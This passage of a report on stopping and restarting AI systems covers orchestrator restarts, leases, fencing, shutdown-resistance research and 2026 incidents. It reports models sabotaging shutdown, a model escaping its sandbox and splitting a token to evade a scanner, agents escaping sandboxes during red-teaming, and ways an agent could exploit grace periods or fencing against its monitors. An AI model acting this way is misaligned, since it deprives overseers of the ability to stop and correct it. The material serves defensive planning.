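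The company may also rent a standby site, a second set of machines in another city that takes over when the first stops responding. The standby site might wait several minutes before taking over, so that a brief network fault doesn't trigger it. If staff stop the agent at noon and check a minute later that it is gone, it could still start running in the other city several minutes after that.

### How Kubernetes replaces a deleted copy

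Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, runs each copy of a program in a unit called a pod. A controller called a ReplicaSet keeps the declared number of copies running. It replaces a missing copy whether a machine failed or someone deleted the copy on purpose, according to the Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet*.

Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* sets out what happens when an employee deletes one copy by hand:

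1. Kubernetes marks the copy as terminating and gives it a grace period, 30 seconds by default.
2. If the developers have written a clean-up step, the copy's machine runs it.
3. The machine sends the program a stop signal, which asks it to finish and exit.
4. Meanwhile, the controller no longer counts the copy as running, so it starts a replacement.
5. When the grace period ends, the machine forcibly kills whatever is still running.

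The wait can last longer than 30 seconds. A clean-up step still running when the time runs out gets 2 more seconds, and if the machine's management software restarts during the wait, the full grace period starts again.

The replacement doesn't wait for the old copy to exit, so more copies than the declared number can run for a while. Suppose an employee tries to stop payments by deleting all three copies of the invoice agent, and the replacements take 10 seconds to start. If the old copies use their full grace period, six copies will be running and able to make payments for the next 20 seconds.

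Forcing the deletion removes the wait, but Kubernetes then deletes the copy from its records without confirming that the program has stopped. It displays a warning that the program may keep running indefinitely.

How a program ended can also affect whether it restarts. A ReplicaSet allows only one restart policy, which restarts the program even after a clean exit. For one-off jobs, developers often choose a policy that restarts the program only after a failure. A forced kill counts as a failure, so killing the job's process directly may trigger a restart that asking it to exit might avoid. Even with a policy of never restarting, faults in the orchestrator can occasionally cause a program to run again.

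Controlled isolation can also trigger recovery. Kubernetes can check a program's health at regular intervals and restart it after repeated failures. If the invoice agent's health check includes a test request to the model, the agent will fail the check when the model's output is cut off. The restart then erases the in-memory conversation that investigators wanted to read. Investigators can stop the controller from managing a copy by changing the copy's label, but the controller will start a replacement unless they also lower the declared number of copies.

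Cutting a machine's network connection also blocks the orchestrator's instruction to stop, so the isolated copy keeps running. After a timeout, the orchestrator may start a replacement on a machine that is still connected, and the replacement can make payments.

### Killing against restarting

A simple model shows how much depends on whether the restarter is still on. Suppose that staff kill each running copy at a rate *k*, and that the orchestrator restarts each dead copy at a rate *r*. If *x* is the share of copies running, it changes over time as

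d*x*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *x*) − *kx*.

The first term counts restarts and the second counts kills. The share settles where they are equal, at

*x* = *r*/(*r* + *k*).

If a copy runs for 60 seconds on average before someone kills it, and a dead copy takes 10 seconds on average to return, *k* is 1/60 per second and *r* is 1/10. The share of copies running then settles at about 86 percent within half a minute and stays there as long as the killing and restarting continue.

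If staff disable the restarter first, *r* is zero and the share falls as e^(−*kt*). After five minutes it is e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, even though staff kill copies at the same rate as before.

| What staff do | Share of copies running |
|---|---|
| Kill each copy after 60 seconds on average | Settles at 86 percent |
| Kill twice as fast | Settles at 75 percent |
| Kill ten times as fast | Settles at about 38 percent |
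| Disable the restarter, then kill at the original rate | Under 1 percent after five minutes, and still falling |

To get the share down to 1 percent just by killing copies, staff would have to kill each one within about a tenth of a second of its return. The order of the steps therefore matters much more than how fast staff kill the copies. With only three copies, all three would be down at once about 0.3 percent of the time, so staff who checked at such a moment might wrongly conclude that they had finished.

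The model assumes a constant restart rate, but Kubernetes waits longer between restarts when a program keeps crashing. It restarts the program immediately after the first crash, then waits 10 seconds, then 20, and so on up to five minutes. If the program runs for a minute after each restart, the delay reaches five minutes after about 12 minutes, and from then on each copy runs about 17 percent of the time. This delay applies only to restarts inside the same pod. If an employee deletes the pod, the controller creates a new one and the delay resets. The system may therefore recover faster when an employee deletes copies than when an employee makes them crash.

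The result also changes if the copies restart each other, as they might if an agent used stolen credentials to launch more of itself. Restarts then need a surviving copy, so the first term becomes *rx*(1 − *x*). With the same rates, the share settles at 1 − *k*/*r*, or 83 percent, which is hardly better. But if staff kill each copy in under 10 seconds on average, faster than the survivors can start new ones, the share falls to zero and stays there. Killing copies quickly enough therefore works when restarts depend on surviving copies, but not when an orchestrator keeps running after every copy is dead.

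### Turning off the restarter

In Kubernetes, staff usually disable the restarter by setting the declared number of copies to zero. The controller then deletes the existing copies and doesn't replace them. But staff have to change the number in the right place. A ReplicaSet usually belongs to a higher-level controller called a Deployment, which will probably restore the old number if staff change only the ReplicaSet. Some companies also keep the number in a configuration file and run a program that reapplies the file every few minutes, which can also restore the old number.

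Staff can also delete the controller. By default this deletes the copies of the agent it manages too, but one option leaves them running. An employee might choose that option to preserve the copies' memory for investigators, but a colleague who sees no controller might then assume the agent is gone. If someone later creates a new controller with the same selection rule, it takes over the old copies.

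Staff should also disable automatic takeover at the standby site before they stop the main one, and pause the queue so that it doesn't pass unfinished invoices to whatever starts next. The agent's credentials must not allow it to change any of these settings, since a model's output could otherwise set the number back to three.

Some commercial products now combine these steps. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sells an "AI Kill Switch" that terminates an agent where it runs, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its access to the customer's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. In the model's terms, blocking new launches sets *r* to zero, at least on the machines the product monitors. A copy at a supplier or on an unmonitored cloud account would presumably be beyond the product's reach. Ariel Parnes of the security company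 Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than identifying the right one in time and proving afterwards what it did.

### Leases

Recovery must avoid giving the same work to two copies of the system at once. A lease, which is a right that expires unless its holder renews it, can help prevent this. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A computer with a lease can rely on its local copy for a fixed time. If it crashes or loses its connection, the server only has to wait for the lease to expire before letting another computer change the file. emptysqua.re's *Leases*, an engineer's review of the paper, says it appears to be the starting point for timed leases in distributed systems.

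Suppose the three copies of the invoice agent share one 60-second lease, and only the copy that holds it may make payments. If staff kill that copy, another acquires the lease and payments resume within about a minute. If staff instead shut down the service that grants the lease, no copy can renew or acquire it, so payments should stop within 60 seconds even if all three copies are still running.

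Gray and Cheriton favour short leases, which limit the delay after a failure. Choosing a lease length for an emergency stop involves the same tradeoff as choosing how long licences for AI chips should last.

The lease guarantee covers machines that crash or lose messages, but not machines that behave arbitrarily. A copy with altered code could ignore the expiry and keep paying. Even a correct program can pay after its lease expires. It might check the lease at second 59, pause for five seconds because its machine is busy, and send a payment at second 64.

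The company can prevent this by moving the check to the proxy that holds the bank key. Each new lease gets a higher number than the last, and the copy holding the lease attaches that number to every payment request. The proxy rejects any request whose lease has expired or whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. A late request from the old holder then fails, whatever that copy's clock shows or its code does.

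### Fencing: why clusters cut the power

Some resources can't check a lease, such as a shared disk that may accept writes from any machine connected to it. When a machine in a cluster (a group of machines that share work) stops responding, the others can't detect whether it is still running. Red Hat, which sells software for managing clusters, notes that a loss of power looks the same from outside as a loss of network connection. If the cluster wrongly treats the machine as off and starts that machine's database on another one, two copies may write to the same files and corrupt them.

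Fencing avoids this by making sure the silent machine can no longer act. Another machine takes over its work only after that. The most common method, called STONITH ("Shoot The Other Node In The Head"), is to cut the silent machine's power. The other method, fabric fencing, leaves the machine on but cuts its access to something it needs, such as a shared disk or the network. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* says that fencing is the only way to be completely sure the data is safe.

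The methods differ in what happens afterwards:

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves | How the machine returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fencing | Every program on the machine | Data on its drives | By default, the cluster reboots it |
| Cutting access to shared storage | Reads and writes on the shared disk | Running programs, their memory and their network connections | An administrator investigates, then reboots it |
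| Cutting access to the network | Traffic over that network | Running programs, their memory and any storage attached by another route | An administrator investigates, then reboots it |

Power fencing is the more forceful method, but the machine can be back within minutes without anyone deciding to restart it, because Red Hat's default action is "reboot". A machine cut off from storage or the network normally stays out of the cluster until a person has found the fault, and some storage and network devices also require a separate command to restore access. Staff who use fencing equipment for an emergency stop should therefore set its action to "off".

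Even then, the cluster will start the same programs on another machine. Fencing exists to make that restart safe by ensuring that the old copy isn't still running alongside the new one. An emergency stop must also prevent the restart, so that no copy runs.

Marking a failed machine as out of service can also restart its work elsewhere. Red Hat's *Detach volumes after non-graceful node shutdown* tells administrators to check that the machine is completely off before they mark it. Once they mark it, the orchestrator removes the copies assigned to that machine and creates replacements on others. An employee who unplugs the invoice agent's server and then marks it as out of service could therefore start the agent again.

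When a program's copies have fixed identities, Kubernetes doesn't automatically delete a copy on an unreachable machine, because a second copy with the same identity could cause data loss. An administrator can still force the deletion. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that by doing so, the administrator asserts that the old copy will never contact the others again. Kubernetes can't check this, but it creates the second copy anyway.

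### What fencing teaches about cutting power

Fencing systems routinely cut power to individual machines, and their manuals warn of mistakes that would also make an emergency power cut fail. For example, if a server has two power supplies and the fencing system turns one off and on again before turning off the other, the server never loses power. Red Hat therefore requires both supplies to be off before either is turned back on.

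An "off" command may also start a graceful shutdown, because many servers treat it like a press of the power button, which asks the operating system to shut down cleanly. According to Red Hat's *Configuring ACPI for use with integrated fence devices*, this can take four seconds or more, and a machine that freezes during the shutdown may not turn off at all. Administrators have to disable this response beforehand. Red Hat's instructions for one widely used control program also warn that the program may report success before the power is off.

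Fencing equipment has to be independent of the machine it shuts down. It should not use the same network as the cluster, and at least one fencing device should not share the machine's power supply. Logging in to a machine and telling it to shut down is acceptable only in tests, because it depends on the machine working properly.

An agent could also misuse fencing equipment. In Red Hat's clusters, any machine can normally fence any other, so an agent that took over one machine could cut the power to the machines that monitor it. Companies that run agents on such clusters should probably keep the fencing controls on a separate network that the agents cannot reach.

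### When a system can see the stop coming

An orchestrator has no aim of its own when it restarts a program, but an AI agent could have a reason to interfere with its shutdown, and a grace period gives it time to do so. It could use the 30 seconds to save its notes, but also to send the remaining payments or copy a credential to another machine. Control Room's delay of up to 35 seconds would give an agent a similar opportunity if it knew someone had stopped its job.

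The stop signal goes to the program, and it reaches the model only if the program includes it in the conversation. Developers can write the program so that it saves the state itself and sends nothing further to the model. This doesn't help if the agent finds out another way, for example by reading staff emails about the shutdown. Revoking the agent's keys before the grace period begins is safer, because any extra rounds can then do little harm. A program with a recent checkpoint may need almost no grace period.

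A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers have looked for designs that remove this reason to resist.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error while operators repeatedly interrupt them. An agent that earns less reward when interrupted may learn to avoid interruptions. The paper shows that Q-learning, a common learning method, doesn't acquire this bias, because it rates each action by the best that could follow, even if an operator then stepped in. Sarsa, a related method, rates actions by what actually followed, so it needs a small modification to avoid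 the bias. The result applies to interruptions after which the agent resumes, and is less reassuring about a permanent stop or an agent that can work out that a stop is coming.

Thornley (2025), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. Under conditions that seem innocuous, such agents will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a solution requires unusual preferences. Some must be incomplete, so that the agent neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Others must give one consideration absolute priority, so that no amount of anything else can outweigh it. An agent that gave absolute priority to accepting a stop would not use its grace period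 to resist, however much work was left.

It is unclear how to reliably train such preferences into a language model. Perez reviewed about 130 sources for his study of stopping AI systems and found real progress on the problem of shutdown resistance, but no robust solution.

Conitzer explores the opposite approach of making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second choice. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with an off switch between them. Developers would make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any dangerous capability would let the system out. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down if the system visits it. If the system gained unrestricted access to the web, it could achieve its main goal immediately and would have no need to use that access for anything else.

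The proposal creates problems both before shutdown and when the company wants to restart the system. A system that wants to be off may first change the world to make sure its plan succeeds, or create other AI systems to check that it did. Conitzer would ask it to shut down quickly and gracefully, but a model previously trained to complete every objective might still finish its work first. A system that wants to be off would also have a reason to prevent its own restart. It might disable the orchestrator, which would help in an emergency, or destroy its stored weights and their backups, which the company might not want.

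Operators could also defeat the failsafe themselves by turning the system back on immediately after a shutdown, behind a stronger inner sandbox. Conitzer worries that competition would push developers to do this repeatedly. His proposal therefore depends on operators treating a shutdown as evidence of a dangerous capability, even though their infrastructure is built to handle shutdowns as faults to repair.

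In tests, resistance to shutdown varies greatly with the model and the situation. The safety organisation Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, but rates are much lower in benign scenarios. Those lower rates are a poor basis for emergency planning, because an emergency is unlikely to be a benign scenario.

### Why a pause may meet less resistance than deletion

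Suppose an agent values a day's work at 1 unit if it happens today, and at 0.99 times the previous day's value for each day after that. If it starts today and never stops, the total is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 units. Pausing it for the first three days reduces the total by 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 3 units, while deleting it today removes all 100.

The difference affects how much risk the agent should take. This comparison assumes that operators will delete the agent if it resists and fails. If it accepts a three-day pause, it keeps about 97, so resisting is worthwhile only if it has more than a 97 percent chance of success. If it already faces deletion, failing leaves it no worse off, so on these assumptions even a 1 percent chance is worth taking.

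The gap is wider for more patient agents. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, the total is 1,000, but an agent still loses only about 3 from a three-day pause. This fits Thornley's result that patient agents will give up more to influence the shutdown button, but it also suggests that they should mind a short pause relatively little.

The agent's loss also depends on how long the pause lasts and whether the agent believes it will end. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses 26 from a 30-day pause and 97 from a one-year pause, almost as much as from deletion. If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a pause will be permanent, an expected loss of about 3 rises to nearly 13. Operators who announce a pause and then delete the system make their next announcement less believable, at least to any system that can read about it.

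An agent may also avoid a restart because of what it would lose. Conitzer cites experiments in which game-playing agents, trained to seek out unfamiliar situations, avoided dying because death returned them to the beginning of the game, which had become too familiar. A language-model agent that loses its conversation when it is stopped may similarly have to start a long task again. Saving the agent's state before a pause would reduce that loss, although operators may not want to restore the state of an agent they distrust.

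All this assumes that the agent has a stable goal and weighs its future in roughly this way, and it isn't clear that current language models do either. A model might resist because its training rewarded finishing tasks, or because it is imitating stories about machines that fight for survival. In either case, a promise about next week might not change its behavior.

### Preserved weights and retraining

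Anthropic made a promise of this kind in November 2025. It committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional tests when they faced replacement. The commitment makes retirement reversible, so the loss from retirement in the example above should fall from that of a deletion towards that of a pause.

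How far it moves depends on what the model values. Stored weights do no work, and the commitment to keep them includes no date for running the model again. An agent that cares only about its work and discounts by a factor of 0.99 a day would lose 97 of its 100 units in a year of storage. The commitment should matter more to a patient agent that thinks it will probably return, or to one that cares about continuing to exist in some form.

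An unconditional promise also removes part of the penalty for resisting. The 97 percent threshold came from the threat of deletion after a failed attempt. If the company will keep the weights whatever the model does, a failed attempt might lead only to a longer pause. The promise gives the model less reason both to resist and to fear being caught, and arithmetic alone can't determine which effect is larger.

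Retraining also weakens the promise, because operators who stop a misbehaving agent usually want to change it before they restart it. If the changed model pursues its original goal half as effectively, a three-day stop sets that goal back by about 51 units instead of 3. If it pursues something else entirely, the loss is 100 units, the same as from deletion. Storing the old weights helps only if somebody eventually runs them. An agent that expected retraining could therefore have as much reason to resist a brief stop as a permanent one.

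Operators can sometimes fix a problem without changing the model's goals. Perez describes how Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after the US government's directive of June 2026, once it had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around the safeguards. Because a classifier screens requests from outside the model, a shutdown for this kind of repair is closer to a pause. If the model itself had dangerous aims, operators would have to change those aims or leave it off.

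Preserving the weights of such a model creates a risk, because anyone who obtained them could run it again. A company can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights, storing them offline and dividing the key among several people. The orchestrator's account should have no access to the weights, because the orchestrator could restart the model if its settings still specify three copies.

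## Restarting the system after a stop

Most companies that stop an AI system want to use it again. But "restart" can mean at least four different things, and staff who haven't agreed which one they mean can bring the fault back with the system.

### Four kinds of restart

Staff can resume the old program from memory, continue from a checkpoint, reload the same model and program with a clean state, or redeploy a system they have changed. Each of these needs something that the stop may have destroyed:

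| Kind of restart | What comes back | What must survive the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from memory | The program exactly as it was, including its conversation with the model | The contents of memory, either on a powered machine or in a file |
| Continuing from a checkpoint | The program as it was at the last save | A complete checkpoint on a drive |
| Reloading with a clean state | The same weights, program and settings, without notes or conversations | An intact copy of the weights and the program |
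| Redeploying a changed system | A new version of the model, the program or the safeguards | Enough evidence to work out what to change |

Controlled isolation keeps all four options possible, provided the isolated program doesn't overwrite its own records. A power cut rules out resuming from memory unless staff copied the memory first, and it may destroy some evidence. Reloading with a clean state depends least on how staff stopped the system, because they can reinstall the program and weights from a copy kept elsewhere.

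A resumed program also works from old information. Suppose staff pause the invoice agent's virtual machine on Monday and resume it on Thursday. The agent's memory still lists a $2,000 invoice as the next one to pay, although a clerk paid it by hand on Tuesday, so the agent tries to pay it again. An expired bank login could block the second payment, but staff can't rely on that.

### Why a perfect resume can be the wrong one

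Recovery software is designed to resume good work that was interrupted by accident, which is usually appropriate after a power failure. After an emergency stop, the work itself is suspect. Crash consistency doesn't help, because it keeps a file structurally valid whether or not its contents are true. If a forged invoice led the agent to record a new account number for a supplier, a good database will preserve that record through the stop, and the restarted agent will send the next payment to the forger.

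A fault can return in other ways besides saved notes. The conversation may still contain an attacker's hidden instructions, and the queue may hold tasks that the agent created while it was misbehaving. A key that someone copied before the stop still gives access to the same account. The agent may also have changed its standing instructions (the text that the program sends at the start of every conversation) if it had permission to edit them.

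OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. An agent that resumes such a task from memory would therefore restart when its instructions have the least influence. Restarting from a clean state puts the instructions back at the start of the context, but the same model would probably lose track of them again on the next long task.

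How staff should restart the system depends on where the fault was. If a power supply failed, they can reasonably continue from a checkpoint. If a malicious invoice caused the problem, they should restart from a clean state, and if the fault was in the model's own behaviour, they should change the system before restarting it.

Training checkpoints save the model's weights, so if a run rewarded the model for cheating on its tasks, the latest checkpoint contains whatever the model learned from that. Staff can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the model may have learned to cheat long before they noticed. If they kept every checkpoint, they could find where the change occurred by testing the middle one, discarding the half that doesn't contain the change, and repeating. A week of checkpoints at 19-minute intervals is about 530, which would take at most 10 tests to search. This works only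 if the tests reliably reveal the cheating and the model learned it at a definite point rather than gradually.

### Bringing the invoice agent back

After a suspected fraud, the company could bring its agent back in five steps:

1. **Preserve a copy for study.** Staff copy the drives, logs, notes, queue and any saved memory to a place that the agent's accounts cannot reach. This comes first because rebuilding the machine overwrites the evidence.
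2. **Rebuild from a trusted version.** Staff erase the machine and install the program and its settings as they stood before the earliest sign of trouble. They also compare the checksum of any stored weights with the original.
3. **Issue new credentials.** Staff replace every key the agent could have read, including keys that belonged to other programs, and end all open sessions.
4. **Reconcile external effects.** Staff compare the agent's log with the bank's list of completed and scheduled payments, and with any payments that clerks made by hand during the stop.
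5. **Reopen in stages.** The agent at first only proposes payments, which a clerk makes. Later it pays small invoices from known suppliers, and eventually the rest.

Choosing the trusted version is difficult because a backup may already contain the fault. The agents in OpenAI's July incident had been exchanging messages since May, so a backup from June could have restored part of the problem. Staff who can't tell when a fault began should install the program from its developers' original source and re-enter the settings by hand.

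Reconciliation needs to start from a date before the fault and cover every payment, including those that look routine. If a payment appears at the bank but not in the log, the power cut may have kept the program from recording it, or somebody may have made it with a stolen key. Both cases look the same on the bank's list, so staff have to check the invoice behind each such payment.

The length of each stage depends on how rare a fault the company wants to detect. If 1 percent of invoices trigger the fault, the chance that 300 invoices all go through correctly is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A clerk would therefore need to see roughly 300 correct proposals in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. This may take a large company a day and a small one three months. Passing this check gives little assurance against an attacker who sends one carefully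 prepared invoice after the checks have ended, which is a reason to keep a permanent limit on large payments.

### Overload at startup

A repaired system can still fail when it restarts, because everyone who has been waiting uses it at once. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operators add a cache that answers 90 percent of requests from recently used data. The service can then accept 3,000 requests a second because only 300 reach the database, but if the cache is empty, all 3,000 reach it.

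The overloaded database responds so slowly that users' programs time out and resend their requests, which engineers call a retry storm. If each program tries up to four times, the load could approach 12,000 requests a second. The database then spends much of its time on requests that have already timed out, and the cache, which might otherwise refill within seconds, stays nearly empty.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for overloads that persist after their trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) points out in a review of the paper that Bronson and colleagues consider the feedback loop sustaining the overload to be the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. An emergency stop could be one such trigger.

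Such a failure began at Amazon on June 13, 2014, when several machines that stored data for SimpleDB, a database service, lost power at the same moment in one data centre. AWS explains that SimpleDB had survived larger failures before, but this time a central service had to remove all the failed machines from its records at once. This slowed its responses to the healthy machines, which timed out and retried. Huang and colleagues report that the outage lasted 4.23 hours and that engineers ended it by reducing the load and restarting servers.

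A larger outage in October 2025 followed a similar course. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, errors in the DynamoDB database lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m., but the whole event continued until 2:20 p.m. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* traces part of the delay to EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers. EC2's management software held a lease on each physical server and stored the results of its status checks in DynamoDB. The leases began to expire while the database was down, and EC2's problems continued for about 12 hours after the database recovered.

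Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and the outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. Companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often restarts go wrong. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by engineers at a large cloud provider, says such failures are rare and that ordinary protections handle the vast majority of faults.

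The usual fix is to turn some requests away until the system catches up. In the database example, if the cache answers a share *h* of requests, the service can accept 300/(1 − *h*) requests a second. The limit is 300 with an empty cache, 600 when the cache answers half, and 1,500 when it answers 80 percent, so operators can raise it as the cache fills. Programs that retry should also wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that they don't all retry at once.

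A restarted AI service could be vulnerable in the same way. Because an agent resends its whole conversation every round, inference engines often keep the results of processing the earlier part and process only what is new. A restart erases those results. If an agent's conversation is 50,000 words long and each round adds 500, the engine must process about a hundred times as much text as usual in the first round after a restart. Thousands of waiting agents might send such requests within the same minute.

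Safety checks can be overloaded too. After a restart, OpenAI's engines would presumably all need new permissions from Control Room at once. If it responded too slowly, the engines would refuse incoming requests, and staff under pressure to restore the service might be tempted to switch the check off. They could avoid this by keeping the weaker fallback model in service and moving requests back to the main model a few percent at a time.

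### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. The technical restart was easy because the company's data was intact and no agent had escaped, but agreeing on what would make the models acceptable again was difficult.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an order on June 12 barring foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended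 both models for everyone.

In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Whether the repair reduced any real danger is disputed. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, the classifier removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government didn't publish a finding that would let anyone check it. Perez notes that the directive itself is unpublished.

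The government decided when the models could return. It approved Mythos for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Government researchers tested the safeguards as they were before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong. That result makes it hard to tell which evidence changed the government's mind.

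The models came back in stages. The version with fewer safeguards returned first because it had few users, who were already vetted. Fable followed worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own products, and access through other companies' clouds was to come later. Until July 7, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the cap, but such a cap limits a surge in demand.

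Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". There was no published standard for reopening, so neither side could be sure what would happen after the next bypass. Anthropic has since proposed a shared score for bypasses, which would at least let developers and governments argue about the same quantities. They would score each bypass on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

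### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI stopped one of its models earlier in 2026 without a government order. The model could work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. Its instructions for one task were to post the results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them to a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

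OpenAI paused internal access and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, because each step could look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

To decide whether the model was ready, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

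Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum and easy to adopt. The owner of the invoice agent could feed the forged invoice to the repaired agent in a test environment with no connection to the bank. But a replay mostly tests for failures that staff have already seen. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour twice, so a replay without misbehaviour could be chance. The company gives no numbers, and the misses it calls "low-severity" include a command that timed out before it ran but would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. A different reviewer might have rated that as more serious.

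### OpenAI's August and September pauses

OpenAI's next stop, immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, was much larger. It halted its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. On August 7, OpenAI told reporters that it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements.

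On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for workloads that ran code from a model, and a single breach was no longer supposed to be enough to reach the internet. Monitors had to cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that gave tools to the most capable models. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work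 it covers. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company restarted the large run on August 28, after the new requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. OpenAI set the requirements and judged that it had met them. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outsiders could hardly assess the new rules on August 18 because OpenAI had not yet published its full account of the incident.

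About three weeks after the large run restarted, the research agent described earlier reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error. The monitoring from the August work raised an alert within minutes, but the isolation had failed again. OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days.

This time, before resuming on October 1, OpenAI tested for failures it had not yet seen by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents meant to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its shutdown systems.

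These findings suggest that the August conditions for restarting were too weak, since the agents could still do much of what they had done in July. However, a determined search will always find some weakness, and OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and the long-horizon model had spent an hour looking for one.

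OpenAI again judged for itself whether it was ready to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses during an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they had not verified this.

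### Startup procedures in chemical plants

The US workplace safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals requires employers, such as chemical plant operators, to write operating procedures for each phase of a process, including startup after an emergency shutdown. An emergency can leave valves in unusual positions and vessels full of half-reacted material, so the steps for an ordinary startup may be dangerous. If employers have significantly changed a plant's equipment, the rule also requires a safety review before hazardous chemicals go back in.

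The main advantage of such procedures is that people write them before the emergency, when nobody is waiting for the plant to reopen. OpenAI wrote much of its August standard during the pause itself. Some of that was unavoidable, because the company couldn't have listed a fault it had never seen. But it could have decided in advance who would approve a restart, what evidence that person would need, and which work would resume first.

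Before restarting an industrial plant, an operator can measure the temperature, pressure and contents of a vessel, but an AI developer has no comparable way to measure what a model will do over a long task and has to infer it from tests. Restarting in stages is therefore more important for AI systems than for plants, because the early stages provide some of the missing measurements.

### Pressure to restart early

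Another day of investigation is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from a repeat incident by more than the cost of keeping the system off. Suppose each day without the invoice agent costs the company $500 in clerks' time, and a repeat of the fraud would cost $40,000. If one more day of investigation lowers the chance of a repeat from 10 percent to 7 percent, it saves $1,200 on average, so the company should wait. Once another day would lower the chance only from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, it would save $200 on average, and the company should restart the agent.

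The answer changes if other people bear most of the loss. If suppliers would suffer $30,000 of the $40,000, a company that counts only its own $10,000 values the first day of investigation at $300 and restarts immediately. AI developers have the same incentive on a larger scale, because they bear the cost of a pause but an incident can also harm outsiders, as the July break-in harmed Hugging Face and others.

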